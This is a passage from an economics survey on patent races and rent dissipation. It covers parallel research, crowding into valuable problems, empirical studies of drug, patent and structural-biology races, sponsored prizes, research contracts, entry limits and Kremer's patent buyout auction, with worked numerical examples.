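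A larger prize V lets tied firms keep up full speed over a longer distance and makes both firms work harder when one step separates them, but it has no effect once the gap is two steps or more. Shorter information delays reduce competition, because the leader can respond before the follower catches up. As the delay approaches zero, firms compete only when they are exactly tied.

### How effort changes with the gap

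Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, also found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. The rival affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. A firm with more steps left can still be in the stronger position if it values the prize more, is more patient or makes progress more cheaply. A monopolist with more to lose than an entrant has to gain may therefore have an advantage throughout a race, as well as in an auction.

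These sharp results depend on progress being certain. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by the same economists, adds luck. In its model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis describes a similar race, like a tug-of-war, which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. Effort falls markedly once one firm leads, but neither firm stops. Vickers also found that in a race with a fixed finishing line, firms work hardest when they are close together and have few stages left.

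Laboratory evidence supports the main pattern, though people give up less readily than the theory predicts. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 two-player races with 94 participants, based on the model with delayed information. Each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and both gained an extra point of knowledge if both invested. The theory predicts that tied players will choose 2, and that when the gap is at least two points, the leader will choose 1 and the follower 0.

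Average effort was about 1.7 for tied players, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Followers still spent far more than predicted, so races with an early leader also wasted money. They wasted significantly less than races that began with a tie.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. According to Kassab and Xie, Zizzo's 2002 test of the *Racing with Uncertainty* model found that leaders did not invest more than followers and that investment did not change with the gap as predicted. A 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues found that stronger product-market competition increased research by firms that were level and reduced it among those behind. The evidence that effort peaks in a close race is therefore stronger than the evidence that a small lead ends the race.

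## When parallel research is worth its cost, and what has been measured

A second firm never improved the odds of discovery in the ten-firm example, but it always did in Loury's model, because each firm's luck was independent of its rivals'. Most real projects fall in between, since rival teams read the same papers and often try related methods. The value of a second team therefore depends on how likely it is to succeed when the first one fails.

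### When a second team pays for itself

Suppose an invention is worth 100, both to society and to the firm that makes it. A research project costs 15 and has a 50 percent chance of success, so one team produces an expected surplus of 35. A second team costs another 15, and the value it adds depends on the correlation between the two projects, meaning how much they tend to succeed or fail together. If both succeed, each team is equally likely to be first.

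| How the projects relate | Correlation | Chance that somebody succeeds | Value added by the second team | Expected winnings of each team | Surplus from both teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one will work | −1 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Independent | 0 | 75% | 25 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Partly alike | 0.4 | 65% | 15 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Both work or neither does | 1 | 50% | 0 | 25 | 20 |

A second team is worth its cost only if the correlation is below 0.4. But it would enter in all four cases, because it can expect to win at least 25, which is more than its cost. Business stealing accounts for none of its expected winnings in the top row and all of them in the bottom row.

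Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that parallel research need not be wasteful. Since nobody knows in advance which project will work, society should usually run several, unless economies of scale make one large project better. They noted that basic research sometimes resembles the top row, because a problem may have only one right approach and nobody knows which it is.

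They also discussed what the sociologist Robert Merton called multiples, discoveries that several teams make independently. Multiples are common, but that doesn't prove there is too much duplication. In the example with independent projects, both teams succeed a quarter of the time, and the second team is still worth funding. But counts of multiples miss the teams that tried and failed, so they understate how much effort overlaps.

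### Why rivals choose similar approaches

A race can also lead teams to choose approaches that are too similar. Suppose each team in the example can use a standard method with a 50 percent chance of success or an unusual one with a 30 percent chance. Each method costs 15, and their chances of success are independent. If both teams use the standard method, they succeed or fail together, and each expects to win 25.

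If one team switches to the unusual method, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 50 to 65 percent, so society gains 15. But neither team has a reason to switch, because switching would lower its own expected winnings from 25 to 22.5 and raise its rival's from 25 to 42.5.

Dasgupta and Maskin proved a general version of this result for two firms. It holds even when the winner receives the full social value of its discovery. When a firm moves away from its rival's approach, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the firm fails. This benefits society, but the firm gains nothing from it.

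They also found that racers tend to spend too much on improving their own results and, in many cases, take too much risk. They did not conclude that total research spending is too high. In their main model, unusual approaches cost more, so firms that crowd into similar approaches save money they should have spent on variety.

The result depends on unusual approaches having some disadvantage. If all approaches are equally promising and cost the same, a firm wins more often by taking a different approach from its rivals. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) cites a 1986 model by Bhattacharya and Mookherjee in which identical firms that are not too risk-averse choose projects as different as possible, which is also the efficient choice.

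Das and Klein's own model adds learning between rivals. Two firms choose between an established method and a new one that may not work at all. Each can see what the other is trying, so a long run without success makes both more pessimistic about the new method. Das and Klein give the example of Alzheimer's research, where one company's failed trials help others decide what to try next. Duplicated work can therefore have some value even when it fails.

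If the two firms are equally good at using the new method, they make the choices that would maximise their joint profit. If one is better at it, the weaker firm continues with the new method for too long. Under strong patent protection, it may even continue when the established method would give it a better chance of immediate success. Its failures discourage its stronger rival from using the new method. In Das and Klein's model, the breakthrough comes soonest on average when patent protection is neither very weak nor complete.

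### Too many teams with good ideas

There can be too many teams even if each has an independent chance of success. In the example, a third independent team would raise the chance of success from 75 to 87.5 percent, which is worth 12.5 and costs 15. Two teams are therefore efficient. With free entry, six would join, because each would expect to win 16.4, more than the cost of 15. The sixth team adds only 1.6 to the expected value of the discovery, and the surplus from six teams is about 8, compared with 45 from two.

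*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (Tandon, 1983) describes the same pattern. When success is uncertain, some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competition can produce more duplication than that increase justifies. The paper also considers firms that can discover different things. Each firm may then do less research than would be best for society, while the industry as a whole produces too much knowledge because too many firms have entered.

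Parallel research is easier to justify if the invention is worth more to society than to the winner. Suppose the prize remains 100 but the social value is 300. The efficient number of teams is then four. Six still enter, but the loss is modest, because six teams produce a surplus of 205, compared with 221 from four. If the social value were 1,000, six would be the efficient number.

If each project cost 60 instead of 15, nobody would enter for a prize of 100, even though a social value of 300 would justify paying for two teams.

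### Spillovers and business stealing

A knowledge spillover is the part of an invention's social value that comes from other firms learning from it. In a 2013 study of American companies, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to measure spillovers and business stealing separately. Two companies can work on similar technology without selling competing products, or compete for the same customers while using different technology. The economists measured how close companies were in each respect, which let them estimate how much one company's research helped others and how much business it took from them.

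Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) report in *On the Direction of Innovation* that spillovers were larger than business stealing, and that research returned about twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. On average, then, companies appear to do too little research.

This average is weak evidence about any particular race, because most of these companies' research has nothing to do with beating a rival to the same invention.

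### Crowding into the most valuable problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani studied a kind of waste that can occur even when total research spending is right. In their model, a fixed number of researchers choose among many open problems, and whoever solves a problem receives its full social value, which removes the usual reason for too little research. Too many researchers still crowd into the most rewarding problems, which Hopenhayn and Squintani call "hot" areas.

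One of their examples has two researchers and two problems, worth 300 and 100. A researcher working alone has a 37.5 percent chance of solving either problem in a given period, and two working on the same problem have a 50 percent chance between them. If one researcher is already working on the larger problem, the other would add 37.5 in expected value either by joining or by working on the smaller problem. But joining brings the newcomer expected winnings of 75, because the newcomer gets the reward half the time that the larger problem is solved.

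This choice doesn't reduce the expected value to society when there is only one period to work in, but it does when there are two. The researchers' work then has an expected value of about 255 if they split up at first, compared with 250 if both start on the larger problem. A valuable problem that nobody solves in the first period can still be solved in the second, so there is less need to hurry. A researcher competing with others gives this too little weight, because somebody else may solve the problem in the meantime.

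The loss is small here, but it can grow when there are many problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated that for a typical distribution of values, with a few very valuable problems and many minor ones, the best allocation of researchers could produce up to about 20 percent more value than the market. They used a model with assumed values, not estimates from real research. The figure also leaves out the cost of moving researchers to new problems after each discovery and the loss from solving the best problems too early. Including these can make the waste much larger.

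When moving between problems is costly, researchers keep joining the best problems until those are no more attractive than the least valuable problem anyone works on. This crowding eliminates the extra value of good problems, which is called rent dissipation across problems. Patents cannot prevent it, because they reward only those who have already solved a problem, and nobody owns the problem beforehand. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research. They also find that the bias towards the best problems disappears when researchers can switch at no cost and do not get in each other's way.

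### Drug companies and their rivals

To measure rent dissipation directly, an economist would need to know the value of the prize, what every racer spent (including those that gave up), and how much later the invention would have arrived if they had spent less. Field studies provide only part of this information.

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, came closest to observing research spending. Ten large pharmaceutical companies gave them internal data covering more than 17 years, broken down by research programme. This let them compare what different companies spent on the same type of drug, whereas most earlier studies had only industry totals. The study covers drug discovery, the search for promising compounds, but not the later clinical trials.

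If companies were matching each other's spending, one company's investment in a programme would rise when a rival's did. Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation, which disappeared once they allowed for scientific opportunities that attracted every company at once. Changes in investment were not correlated across companies either. Each company's spending on a programme tended to stay close to its past level, perhaps because it is expensive to expand or shrink a research team quickly.

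Cockburn and Henderson also tested whether one company's success left less for the others to find, as one would expect in a winner-take-all race. They found instead that companies were more productive when their rivals were getting results. They interpreted this as evidence of large spillovers, and concluded that the more extreme forms of rent dissipation probably don't describe the industry well.

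The study is good evidence against an escalating race in which each company responds to its rivals' latest budget, but weaker evidence against overspending in general. All ten companies could have settled into spending too much and kept their budgets steady, which would produce little correlation between rivals' spending from year to year. Cockburn and Henderson also said that without a measure of the social return, they could not tell whether the industry did too much or too little research.

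### Races in the patent office's files

Patent races are hard to observe because the loser usually leaves no patent on the contested invention. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identify races through patent examiners' rejections. The American patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm can apply for the same invention without knowing that it has already lost. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application as the reason.

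Thompson and Kuhn searched about 4.2 million documents from patent examiners for such rejections. They counted two applications as a race if the second arrived within 18 months of the first. In one case, Cardiac Pacemakers applied in April 2005 to patent ways of detecting events in the heart, and a competitor, Pacesetter, applied for an overlapping patent in December. Both received patents, but Pacesetter had to give up part of what it had claimed.

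They found that 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. The share varied considerably by field:

| Field | Share of patents in races, 2005 |
|---|---|
| Computers | 15.7% |
| Communications | 13% |
| Semiconductors | 10.1% |
| Biotechnology | 4.9% |

Competition in biotechnology may be strong despite the low figure. In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, Thompson suggested that biotechnology firms may avoid races by buying competitors or leaving a field, because losing after paying for medical trials is so expensive. The method also misses any race in which one side gives up before applying for a patent, as happens in many models with a clear leader.

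To measure the effect of winning a patent race, Thompson and Kuhn compared firms that had applied within six months of each other. Over such a short period, the order of filing is close to random. The 100 firms with the most patents won about half of these races, and their results varied about as much as coin tosses would.

About 33 percent of the losers abandoned their applications, compared with 18 percent of the winners. The other 67 percent still received a patent, usually a narrower one and about eight months later than the winner. When both firms received patents, the winner did 14 percent more follow-on research, judging by how often its later patents cited the original. The winner's later work also stayed closer to the original invention, while the loser seemed to look for ways around the winner's patent.

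Winning made no measurable difference to a firm's total research spending or profits, as one would expect of large firms that win and lose many races at once. Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, argues that losing a race leads a firm as a whole to innovate more than winning does, because managers have their own reasons to respond to a defeat.

These results suggest that real patent races are less extreme than winner-take-all models. Thompson and Kuhn described them in a 2019 presentation as "Winner Takes More". If the loser keeps part of the reward, each firm gains less by coming first, and a given prize should attract less spending. But even a firm that wins half its races may be spending too much on all of them. The study can show how common races are, but not how much they waste, because patent files contain no research budgets.

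### Speed and quality in structural biology

The clearest measurement of waste from racing comes from academic science, where the prize is credit for publishing first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A researcher can improve a result by working on it longer, but the delay increases the risk that somebody else will publish first. As in Barzel's argument about timing, competition can lead researchers to finish too early, and in this case the work is of lower quality.

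The field has unusually good records because researchers deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each one on objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. To estimate how important each project had looked at the start, they predicted its citations from facts researchers knew then, such as the type of protein and how many papers had already discussed it.

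They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this ranking with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Researchers finished these projects more than two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, so problems that mattered more to other scientists received less careful work.

To test whether important proteins are simply harder to study, Hill and Stein adjusted for each protein's size and complexity, which barely changed the results. They also found that the link between a project's importance and lower quality was weaker among publicly funded groups whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and which cared less about publishing first. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who read that a project was highly competitive expected to work faster and do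 fewer quality checks.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which typically cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimated that researchers had spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse. Under a wider range of cost assumptions, the estimate runs from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

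This puts a monetary value on one consequence of racing, which the patent and drug studies could not do. It can't measure what share of the prize the racers used up, because scientific credit has no market price. Proteins are also unusual because another team can redo a poor structure. When others build directly on the first version of a product, the damage from rushing may be harder to repair.

### Overspending in laboratory contests

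Experimenters can measure dissipation exactly in a laboratory because they set the prize and record everything participants spend. A common design is the Tullock contest, in which participants buy lottery tickets with money the experimenter has given them.

People in contest experiments usually spend much more than the theory predicts. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 survey of 30 such experiments found a median excess of 72 percent. When two people compete for a prize of 100, the theory predicts total spending of 50, and an excess of 72 percent would raise that to 86. With four people, the predicted 75 would become 129, so the group would lose money.

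People may overspend in contests because they enjoy winning for its own sake. In a 2010 experiment by Sheremeta, about 40 percent of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing. They may also misjudge their chances, or spend more freely because the experimenter gave them the money. Players in Kassab and Xie's laboratory races also overspent, except when they were tied.

These experiments show that even a few competitors can dissipate the full value of a prize, and that they can spend more than it is worth when they care about more than the money. The experiments probably overstate the waste in real research, because some research spending brings a discovery forward or reveals something useful to others, and because firms have accountants and investors who may notice repeated losses. The amount of overspending also depends on whether one person receives the whole prize or several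 people share it.

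## Sponsored prizes, research contracts and limits on entry

A government or charity can offer a cash prize for an invention and then let anyone use it. This avoids the high prices that a patent allows, but firms still race to be first, and how much they waste depends on the size of the prize. In Loury's model, the prize that makes firms spend the efficient amount equals the value of the winner's lead over the next firm, which can be far less than the value of the invention.

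Suppose a new medicine sold at its production cost would give patients a benefit worth 200 beyond what they pay. If sales fall steadily as the price rises, the patent holder's most profitable price earns it 100 and leaves patients with 50. The other 50 is a deadweight loss, because some patients would pay more than the production cost but not the holder's price. A cash prize avoids this loss because any firm may then make the medicine, and competition brings the price down to cost.

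Shavell and van Ypersele (2001), in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, expect prizes to bring the largest gains where prices are far above production costs, as with drugs, software and recorded music. Taxpayers have to fund the prizes, and taxes do some economic damage. But a monopoly price works like a tax on a single product, which economists generally think does more damage than a broad tax that raises the same amount.

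### The efficient prize

A firm in Loury's race for a prize P raises its spending until the last unit brings in one unit of expected winnings:

P h′(x) (a + r) / (a + r + h(x))² = 1

As before, h(x) is the firm's own hazard rate, a is its rivals' combined hazard rate and r is the interest rate. Suppose the discovery is worth V to society. Spending is efficient when the last unit adds one unit to the discovery's expected value:

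V h′(x) r / (a + r + h(x))² = 1

The two conditions differ only in the numerator, where the firm's has P(a + r) and society's has V r. They match if the prize is

P = V r/(a + r)

with a at its efficient level. This is also the value of the lead. If the winner had not succeeded, society would have waited for a rival, and the prospect of the rival's discovery was worth V a/(a + r). The winner therefore adds V − V a/(a + r), which equals V r/(a + r).

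In the running example, V is 100, the interest rate is 5 percent and efficient spending is 9 in total. With two firms, each spends 4.5 and has a hazard rate of 0.225 a year, so the efficient prize is 100 × 0.05/0.275, or about 18. When the same two firms raced for 100, they spent 50 in total, and each had a hazard rate of 1.25. On average, the loser would have finished less than ten months later, so the winner's lead was worth only about 4.

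The efficient prize depends on the number of firms:

| Firms | Efficient prize | Expected cost to the sponsor | Firms' joint profit | Gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 81 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 7.4 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 79.0 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 80.1 |
| Free entry | 10 | 9 | 0 | 81 |

Total spending is 9 and the surplus is 81 in every row. With free entry, the racers spend the whole prize, but none of it is wasted because the prize is just large enough to fund the efficient amount of research. Full dissipation is therefore harmful only when the prize is too large. A lone firm needs the full 100 because it has no rivals to take winnings from.

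The sponsor doesn't have to get the prize exactly right. With two firms, a prize of half or double the efficient amount leaves a surplus of about 77, while paying the full 100 leaves only 48.

The efficient prize can be large. In the slower race described earlier, where each unit of spending adds a twentieth as much to the hazard rate, the efficient prize for two firms is about 62. If the discovery is worth 300 to society, the prize rises to 123, which is more than the patent was worth. In the fast race, it is only 33 even when the discovery is worth 300.

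Shapiro (2008), in *Patent Reform*, makes the same argument without Loury's formula. If two firms make an invention at the same moment, each firm's contribution is zero, because society would have got the invention from the other. Shapiro considers, but does not propose, a patent that ends when someone else independently makes the same invention. In the running example, such a patent would bring in 5 a year until the rival succeeded. If the rival kept working at the efficient pace, the patent would be worth 18, the same as the efficient prize. But the rival would earn nothing by finishing and might well stop, in which case the patent would last much longer.

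### What the sponsor knows

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, gave the first formal comparison of patents, prizes and research contracts when researchers know more than the sponsor. According to Shavell and van Ypersele, Wright found that prizes are better than patents if the sponsor's information is good enough. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, apply similar reasoning to several cases:

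| What the sponsor knows | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| The value and cost of each project | Choose the best projects and pay on delivery |
| The value of the project, and that only one firm is qualified | A prize equal to the value |
| The value, but not which firm is most efficient | An auction for the job, or a mix of fixed payments and prizes if speed also matters |
| Neither the value nor the cost | A patent |

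A patent suits the last case because firms use their own knowledge to choose projects and lose their own money if they choose badly.

None of the simple arrangements combines what different firms know. Gallini and Scotchmer describe two firms considering the same project. One has low costs but has seen signs of weak demand, while the other has high costs but has seen signs of strong demand. If they shared their information, the low-cost firm would go ahead, but if they don't, both may stay out.

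A research contract can eliminate the race because the sponsor decides who does the work. In the running example, a sponsor could pay one firm to do 9 worth of research, and the public would keep the entire surplus of 81. But it is hard to make sure that the firm does the research. Taylor (1995) notes in *Digging for Golden Carrots* that sponsors often cannot observe research effort and that courts cannot verify the results.

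Repeated funding is a partial solution. The US National Institutes of Health pays for research in advance and does not withhold money if a project fails, but researchers who deliver little have a harder time getting their next grant. This incentive works only for researchers who expect to apply again.

A sponsor can also combine a prize with a contract. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, by Che, Iossa and Rey, studies sponsors that want both a good idea and a low-cost firm to carry it out. It finds that if the idea is valuable enough, the sponsor should favour the inventor when awarding the contract, and should otherwise put the inventor at a disadvantage. A cash prize serves as an additional incentive.

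### Letting inventors choose between a prize and a patent

In Shavell and van Ypersele's model, a single inventor knows how much customers will want the product, but the government knows only the range of possibilities. If the government has to offer a fixed reward, the best one equals the invention's average social value. This reward encourages too much research on inventions worth less than the average and too little on those worth more.

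In this hypothetical example, an invention costs 80 to develop and is equally likely to have either of two values, but only the inventor knows which. As with the medicine, a patent holder collects half of the social value and another quarter is lost. The table shows society's average gain after research costs.

| Possible values | Patent | Fixed prize of 100 | Prize equal to actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
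| 20 or 180 | 27.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 80 or 120 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The patent does better than the fixed prize when the values are far apart, because the inventor develops only the valuable version. When they are close together, a patent never covers the cost of research, so the fixed prize is better.

The last column depends on the government learning the value before it pays. Shavell and van Ypersele suggest basing the reward on sales, and perhaps adding to it each year. The government would then set the reward after seeing how the product sold, whereas the inventor has to invest based on a forecast. If the government's information is at least as good as that forecast, rewards do better than patents in their model. Sales-based rewards also create new ways to cheat. For example, if the reward for each pill exceeds its production cost, the inventor can profit by buying its own pills. Auctions are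 another way to estimate an invention's value.

Shavell and van Ypersele also consider an optional reward, which lets the inventor take either the money or a patent. Suppose an invention is worth 20 and costs 5 to develop, and its patent would earn 10. The inventor will accept a reward of 10 and do the same research as under a patent. The product will then sell at cost, and society will gain the 5 that monopoly pricing would have destroyed. Inventors with more valuable patents will turn the reward down, so nothing changes for them. Shavell and van Ypersele prove that, however little the government knows, the best optional reward is always better than patents alone.

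They argue that this remains true when several firms race, and they expect industry to accept the optional system because it can only raise profits. The argument is correct for monopoly pricing, but an optional reward cannot reduce the waste from racing, because it never makes winning less profitable. In the two-firm example, the efficient prize is 18 and the patent is worth 100, so every winner would choose the patent and the firms would race as hard as before. Reducing the waste would require replacing the patent with a small prize.

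### Admitting only a few contestants

A sponsor can also limit the number of firms. Suppose each firm in the running example must first spend 3.9 on a laboratory, as in the earlier example with five entrants. The surplus then depends on both the prize and the entry rule:

| Prize | Who may enter | Firms that enter | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Anyone | 5 | about 0 |
| 100 | Two firms | 2 | 40 |
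| 100 | One firm | 1 | 77 |
| about 19 | Anyone | 2 | 73 |

Limiting entry prevents most of the waste if the prize has to stay at 100. If the sponsor can reduce the prize, open entry wastes little, because a small prize attracts few firms.

Entry limits have a different purpose in a research tournament, where the sponsor sets a prize in advance and gives it to the best entry. Taylor showed that free entry is not best in these tournaments, because each researcher works less as the number of contestants grows. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that the best number of contestants is two for a large class of contests.

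An example shows why two contestants can be enough. A sponsor wants contestants to spend a total of 45 on research. Each must also spend 5 to get started, and its chance of winning equals its share of the research spending. Two contestants will spend this much on research for a prize of 90. Their costs total 55, leaving a combined expected profit of 35. Three will do so for a prize of 67.5, with total costs of 60 and a combined expected profit of 7.5. If the sponsor can recover these profits through entry fees, it pays a net 55 with two contestants and 60 with three. Without entry fees, it pays the full prize, so three are cheaper. A single contestant would have no reason to do research, because it would win with any entry.

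With only two contestants, the sponsor's choice of firms matters a great deal. Fullerton and McAfee found that the usual auctions for places in a tournament generally fail to select the best-qualified firms, and they proposed a different type of auction that does select them.

Evidence from software contests supports the idea that most contestants work less when they face more rivals. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, examines 2,775 contestants who were randomly assigned to groups in 755 algorithm-writing contests. Most performed worse when they had more opponents, but the most skilled performed better, which fits Jensen's finding that a firm with at least an even chance of winning works harder when a new rival enters.

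Adding contestants can reduce their total effort when luck occasionally produces extreme results, as Ryvkin and Drugov showed in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*. But a sponsor that admits only two teams may miss an unusual approach that neither team would try.

A sponsor can set a minimum standard instead of adding rivals. Netflix required entries for its 2006 prize to predict film ratings at least 10 percent more accurately than its own system. Drugov and colleagues found that such a standard raises effort most when set at a level of performance that contestants are especially likely to reach. With that standard in place, winner-take-all produces the most effort under many common patterns of luck, although splitting the prize can work better when extreme results are likely. A sponsor can use these results to get as much effort as possible from a given budget,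 but that may be more than the efficient amount.

### Exclusive rights before the work is finished

The strictest limit on entry gives one firm the exclusive right to develop an idea. Barzel suggested that governments could grant or auction such rights to stop firms from inventing too early. Kitch replied that the patent system already works this way, because a patent often covers much more than the inventor has built. For example, the patent on the two-electrode vacuum tube also covered the later three-electrode tube, although only the three-electrode tube could amplify a signal.

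Kitch called this the prospect theory of patents and compared it to mining claims in the American West. A prospector could claim the exclusive right to develop a site without showing that the minerals were worth extracting. Similarly, the holder of an early patent can develop the technology at a sensible pace and coordinate the work of other firms without fear that a rival will take the reward. Kitch thought patents were better than auctions because they also give people a reason to look for promising ideas.

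Firms may race for the claim instead. In the running example, a firm that can develop the invention alone expects a profit of 81, so the claim is worth 81. Suppose a firm must spend 8.1 to compete for it, and extra firms do not make the idea come any sooner. If anyone can enter, ten firms will, and together they will spend the entire 81. If only two firms notice the opportunity, they will spend 16.2 and leave about 65, compared with 48 when two firms race for the finished invention. Early claims therefore help most when few firms can see what an idea might be worth. Kitch acknowledged that several firms often see the same possibility, and that each must then fear coming second.

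An exclusive right can also block improvements. Shavell and van Ypersele give the example of James Watt, who refused to let Jonathan Hornblower and Richard Trevithick improve on his patented steam engine, so they had to wait until the patent expired in 1800 to develop their high-pressure engines. Under a prize system, anyone could have improved Watt's engine.

### Whether the sponsor pays

Once an inventor has done the work, the sponsor can save money by finding fault with it. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a method of measuring longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but he had to wait until 1773 for part of the money because of a bitter dispute over the conditions. Gallini and Scotchmer warn that sponsors of proposed vaccine prizes could also easily invent reasons not to pay.

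If firms believe they have only a 50% chance of being paid, a prize of 36 motivates them no more than a guaranteed prize of 18. A sponsor with a poor reputation therefore has to promise more to get the same research. Making the reward optional protects inventors, since they can keep the patent if the offer is too low, but a small prize meant to reduce spending in a race can't give them that option.

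A sponsor can also be right to withhold a prize. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society of England withheld a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of grain, because none of the entries worked well enough in a field trial. The following year it gave the medal to an improved machine from one of the same manufacturers.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The society's records provide some of the best evidence on whether prizes encourage invention. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies its annual competitions from 1839 to 1939, which had 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The society announced most prizes a year in advance, and its engineers tested the machines, often on working farms.

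Over the whole period, doubling the prize money for a type of machine increased entries by about 7 percent, and each additional medal increased them by about 12 percent. More entries do not necessarily mean more innovation, so Brunt and colleagues also counted British patents in the same fields, including those of inventors who never entered.

A simple comparison could be misleading because the society might have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly, but between 1856 and 1872 it rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. In those years, an additional medal increased the number of patents in a field by about 8 percent, and the number that inventors later paid to renew by about 18 percent. Doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1 percent. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents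 over the full century.

Some inventors may have delayed their patents until a prize was due, or moved from one type of machine to another. The working paper found no significant sign of such switching. The published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), concludes more cautiously that switching explains part of the increase. The records do not include research spending, so they cannot show whether the extra inventions were worth their cost.

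Manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winning did not cover their expenses. The prize money averaged only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. Firms entered anyway because an award was excellent advertising. Similarly, 26 teams spent more than $100 million in total competing for the $10 million offered by the 2004 X Prize for private spaceflight. A sponsor trying to limit a race therefore has to count the publicity and future sales from winning as part of the prize. If these are already worth 18 in the running example, any added cash will make the firms spend too much.

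The Royal Agricultural Society let inventors keep their patents and still compete for prizes, but the Royal Society of Arts in London, founded in 1754, refused to give prizes for patented inventions. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually chose a patent instead. Shavell and van Ypersele's model predicts this pattern when inventors can choose. By 1782 the Royal Society of Arts had proposed 5,932 cash prizes and paid out only about a third of them, partly because few people claimed them. It eventually gave up offering prizes for inventions and campaigned for better patent laws.

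## Patent buyouts

To replace a patent with cash, a sponsor has to know what the invention is worth. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed estimating this by having other companies in the industry bid for the patent in an auction. The government would use their bids to set the price at which it offered to buy the patent and let everyone use it. The scheme deals well with monopoly pricing but does much less to reduce the waste from racing, because the inventor sells only if the offer is at least as good as keeping the patent, so the reward for winning the race is no smaller.

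### How the auction works

Before the research starts, an inventor may know far more about a project than anyone else. Once a new drug has passed its clinical trials, however, other drug companies can make a reasonable guess at what it will earn. Kremer's mechanism uses their knowledge in five steps:

1. An inventor who wants to sell a patent asks for an auction and covers its administrative costs.
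2. Other companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
3. The government estimates the patent's market value from the bids and offers the inventor that value times a fixed markup.
4. The inventor accepts, or refuses and keeps the patent.
5. The government places most of the patents it buys in the public domain, where anyone may use them. It sells the rest, chosen at random, to the highest bidder.

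The random sales give companies a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth. If the government put every patent in the public domain, bidders would never have to pay and could bid any amount. When there is a sale, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A company that bids more than it thinks the patent is worth may overpay, and one that bids less may miss a bargain. Even rare sales have this effect, because bidders pay nothing when there is no sale.

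The medicine from the discussion of prizes is worth 200 to society if it sells at its production cost, and 100 to a patent holder. Suppose five companies bid 105, 95, 80, 70 and 60 for the patent. Kremer suggested estimating the patent's value to its holder from the third-highest bid, so that one or two extreme bids cannot distort the estimate. If patents in earlier auctions were typically worth 1.25 times the third-highest bid, the estimate is 1.25 × 80 = 100. The government multiplies this by a markup of 2 and offers 200, which the inventor accepts.

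Suppose also that the government sells one patent in ten. Nine times out of ten, it spends 200 and any firm can make the medicine. In the remaining case, the highest bidder pays 95 and becomes the new monopolist, which reduces the government's cost to 105.

### Why the price includes a markup

The markup is meant to raise the inventor's reward from the patent's private value to the invention's social value. Kremer started from studies suggesting that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the company that pays for it. Those inventions were sold at monopoly prices, and Kremer estimated that selling them at cost would raise their social value by a quarter, which brings the ratio of social to private value to 2.5.

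Kremer then guessed that a quarter of research money goes into duplicating existing products. If that money produces nothing of value, the return on original research is a third higher than the average, and the ratio becomes 3.33. He based the guess on work by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, who found that competitors had imitated 60 percent of a sample of patented inventions within four years, at about two-thirds of the original cost. Kremer mostly used the more cautious figure of 2.

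A markup is also needed for the auction to work when the inventor knows more than the bidders. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely, while the inventor knows the exact figure. Without a markup, if they bid the average of 100, only inventors whose patents are worth less than 100 will sell. Those patents are worth 75 on average, so bidders will offer 75. Then only inventors whose patents are worth less than 75 will sell, and the bids keep falling until they reach 50 and nobody sells.

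With a markup of 2, a bid of 100 leads to an offer of 200, which every inventor accepts. Bidders can then safely bid the average. In this example, any markup of at least 1.5 has the same effect. Kremer warned that a markup might not fully solve the problem if a few patents were worth far more than the rest.

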